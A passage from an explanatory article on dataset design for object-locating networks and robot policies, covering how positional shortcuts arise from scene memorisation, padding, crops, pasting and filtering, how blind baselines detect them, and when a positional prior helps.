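A network can still memorise a small number of arrangements as whole scenes. In another experiment by Emukpere and colleagues, each of the five objects appeared in three of five small regions during training and in the other two only during testing. The policy had seen every object and every region, but not every combination. It grasped the right object in 44 percent of attempts with familiar combinations and in none with new ones. The share of attempts that ended near the right object fell from 100 to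 2 percent.

If each region holds one object, those rules allow fewer than 20 arrangements of the table. A policy could learn one movement for each combination of arrangement and request, which would explain why its reaching was perfect in familiar arrangements but collapsed in new ones. The dataset therefore needs enough arrangements that recognising the scene is harder than finding the object.

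### Flaws that reveal the position

Spreading the targets can introduce new clues to where they are. Suppose someone shifts photographs of a centred mug by random amounts and fills the empty strips with grey. A strip 200 pixels wide on the right means the mug is 200 pixels left of the centre. The network can work out the exact position from the strip without recognising a mug, and it will do equally well on a test set made the same way.

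Cropping a large photograph off-centre leaves no strip, but it has other problems. *AIM* (2025), a paper on image classifiers that select the relevant parts of a picture, uses such crops to check whether the selected areas merely follow the centre. For each bird photograph, a program picks one of four off-centre places for the crop. *AIM* warns that a crop may keep only the bird's legs. Four places would also be too few for training a coordinate network, because the birds would cluster around four positions that a network with a heatmap output could learn.

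If a builder pastes only the target into a new place, a network can locate it by detecting the seam around it. Builders can avoid this by cutting out and pasting the distractors in the same way. Moving only the target in an otherwise fixed scene leaves a similar clue even in a perfect simulation, because the target is then the only object out of its usual place.

Filtering can bring a skew back after the builder has removed it. RageVLA's program discards failed replays, so positions awkward for the arm may end up with fewer demonstrations. Instructions such as "the bowl next to the plate" limit how far objects can move, and the program gives those tasks only the smaller displacements. A map of target positions should therefore be made from the finished dataset rather than the placement rule.

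Blind baselines can detect some of these flaws before anyone trains the real network. For the shifted photographs, a builder could train a small network on only the outermost strip of each picture, excluding pictures where the target reaches that strip. If the network beats the best constant guess on new pictures, the border contains information about the target's position. For pasted objects, the builder can train the same network on the original backgrounds without the objects, and it should do no better than the best constant guess.

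### When to keep the prior

Sometimes position is informative. Suppose two mugs look alike in a dim kitchen, and in the past the requested one has been by the sink four times as often as on the shelf. A network that always picks the mug by the sink is right 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for one that ignores position. If the owner rearranges the kitchen and the odds reverse, the network that picks the mug by the sink is right only 20 percent of the time.

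If only average accuracy matters, the prior is worth using as long as a reversal is less likely than not. But the prior could lower accuracy by as much as it could raise it, 30 percentage points, and a builder who doesn't know where people will use the network may prefer a dependable accuracy of 50 percent. The choice also depends on how serious a mistake would be.

The prior matters less when the picture is clearer. Fang and colleagues write the ideal combination for a robot policy as

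P(action | picture, instruction) ∝ P(action | picture) × P(instruction | action, picture)

The first factor on the right measures how likely an action is given the scene alone, without the instruction, and the second measures how well the action fits the instruction. For the two mugs, the same rule multiplies the odds from position by the odds from appearance. If position favours the sink by four to one, the network should choose the shelf only if appearance favours the shelf by more than that.

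In the table, the network receives a clue to which mug is the right one, and the clue is correct with a fixed probability. A clue that is correct 70 percent of the time gives odds of 2.3 to one, which is never enough to outweigh the prior, but at 90 percent the odds are nine to one, which is always enough.

| Clue is correct | Clue alone | Clue and prior, odds unchanged | Clue and prior, odds reversed |
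|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 70% | 70% | 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A legitimate prior does no harm when the clue is good, even after the kitchen changes. A positional shortcut would still give 20 percent in the bottom right cell, because the network would predict the sink whatever the clue indicates.

A prior is also safer when it is used only to choose where to look first. In the search experiment described earlier, Zhang found that people searching for an object still tended to look near the centre, though less than people viewing freely. Someone who starts in the wrong place loses a moment and then looks elsewhere, but a network that must answer with one pair of coordinates can't correct itself this way.

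Builders can keep the prior adjustable by leaving it out of the training data. If the training positions are even and the network gives each candidate a reliable probability, a user can multiply those probabilities by the odds for a particular kitchen and rescale them to add up to 1. Suppose the network gives a 70 percent probability that a mug is on the shelf and 30 percent that it is at the sink. If the odds in that kitchen are four to one for the sink, the sink's probability rises to 63 percent. When the owner moves the mugs, the user can change the odds without retraining the network.
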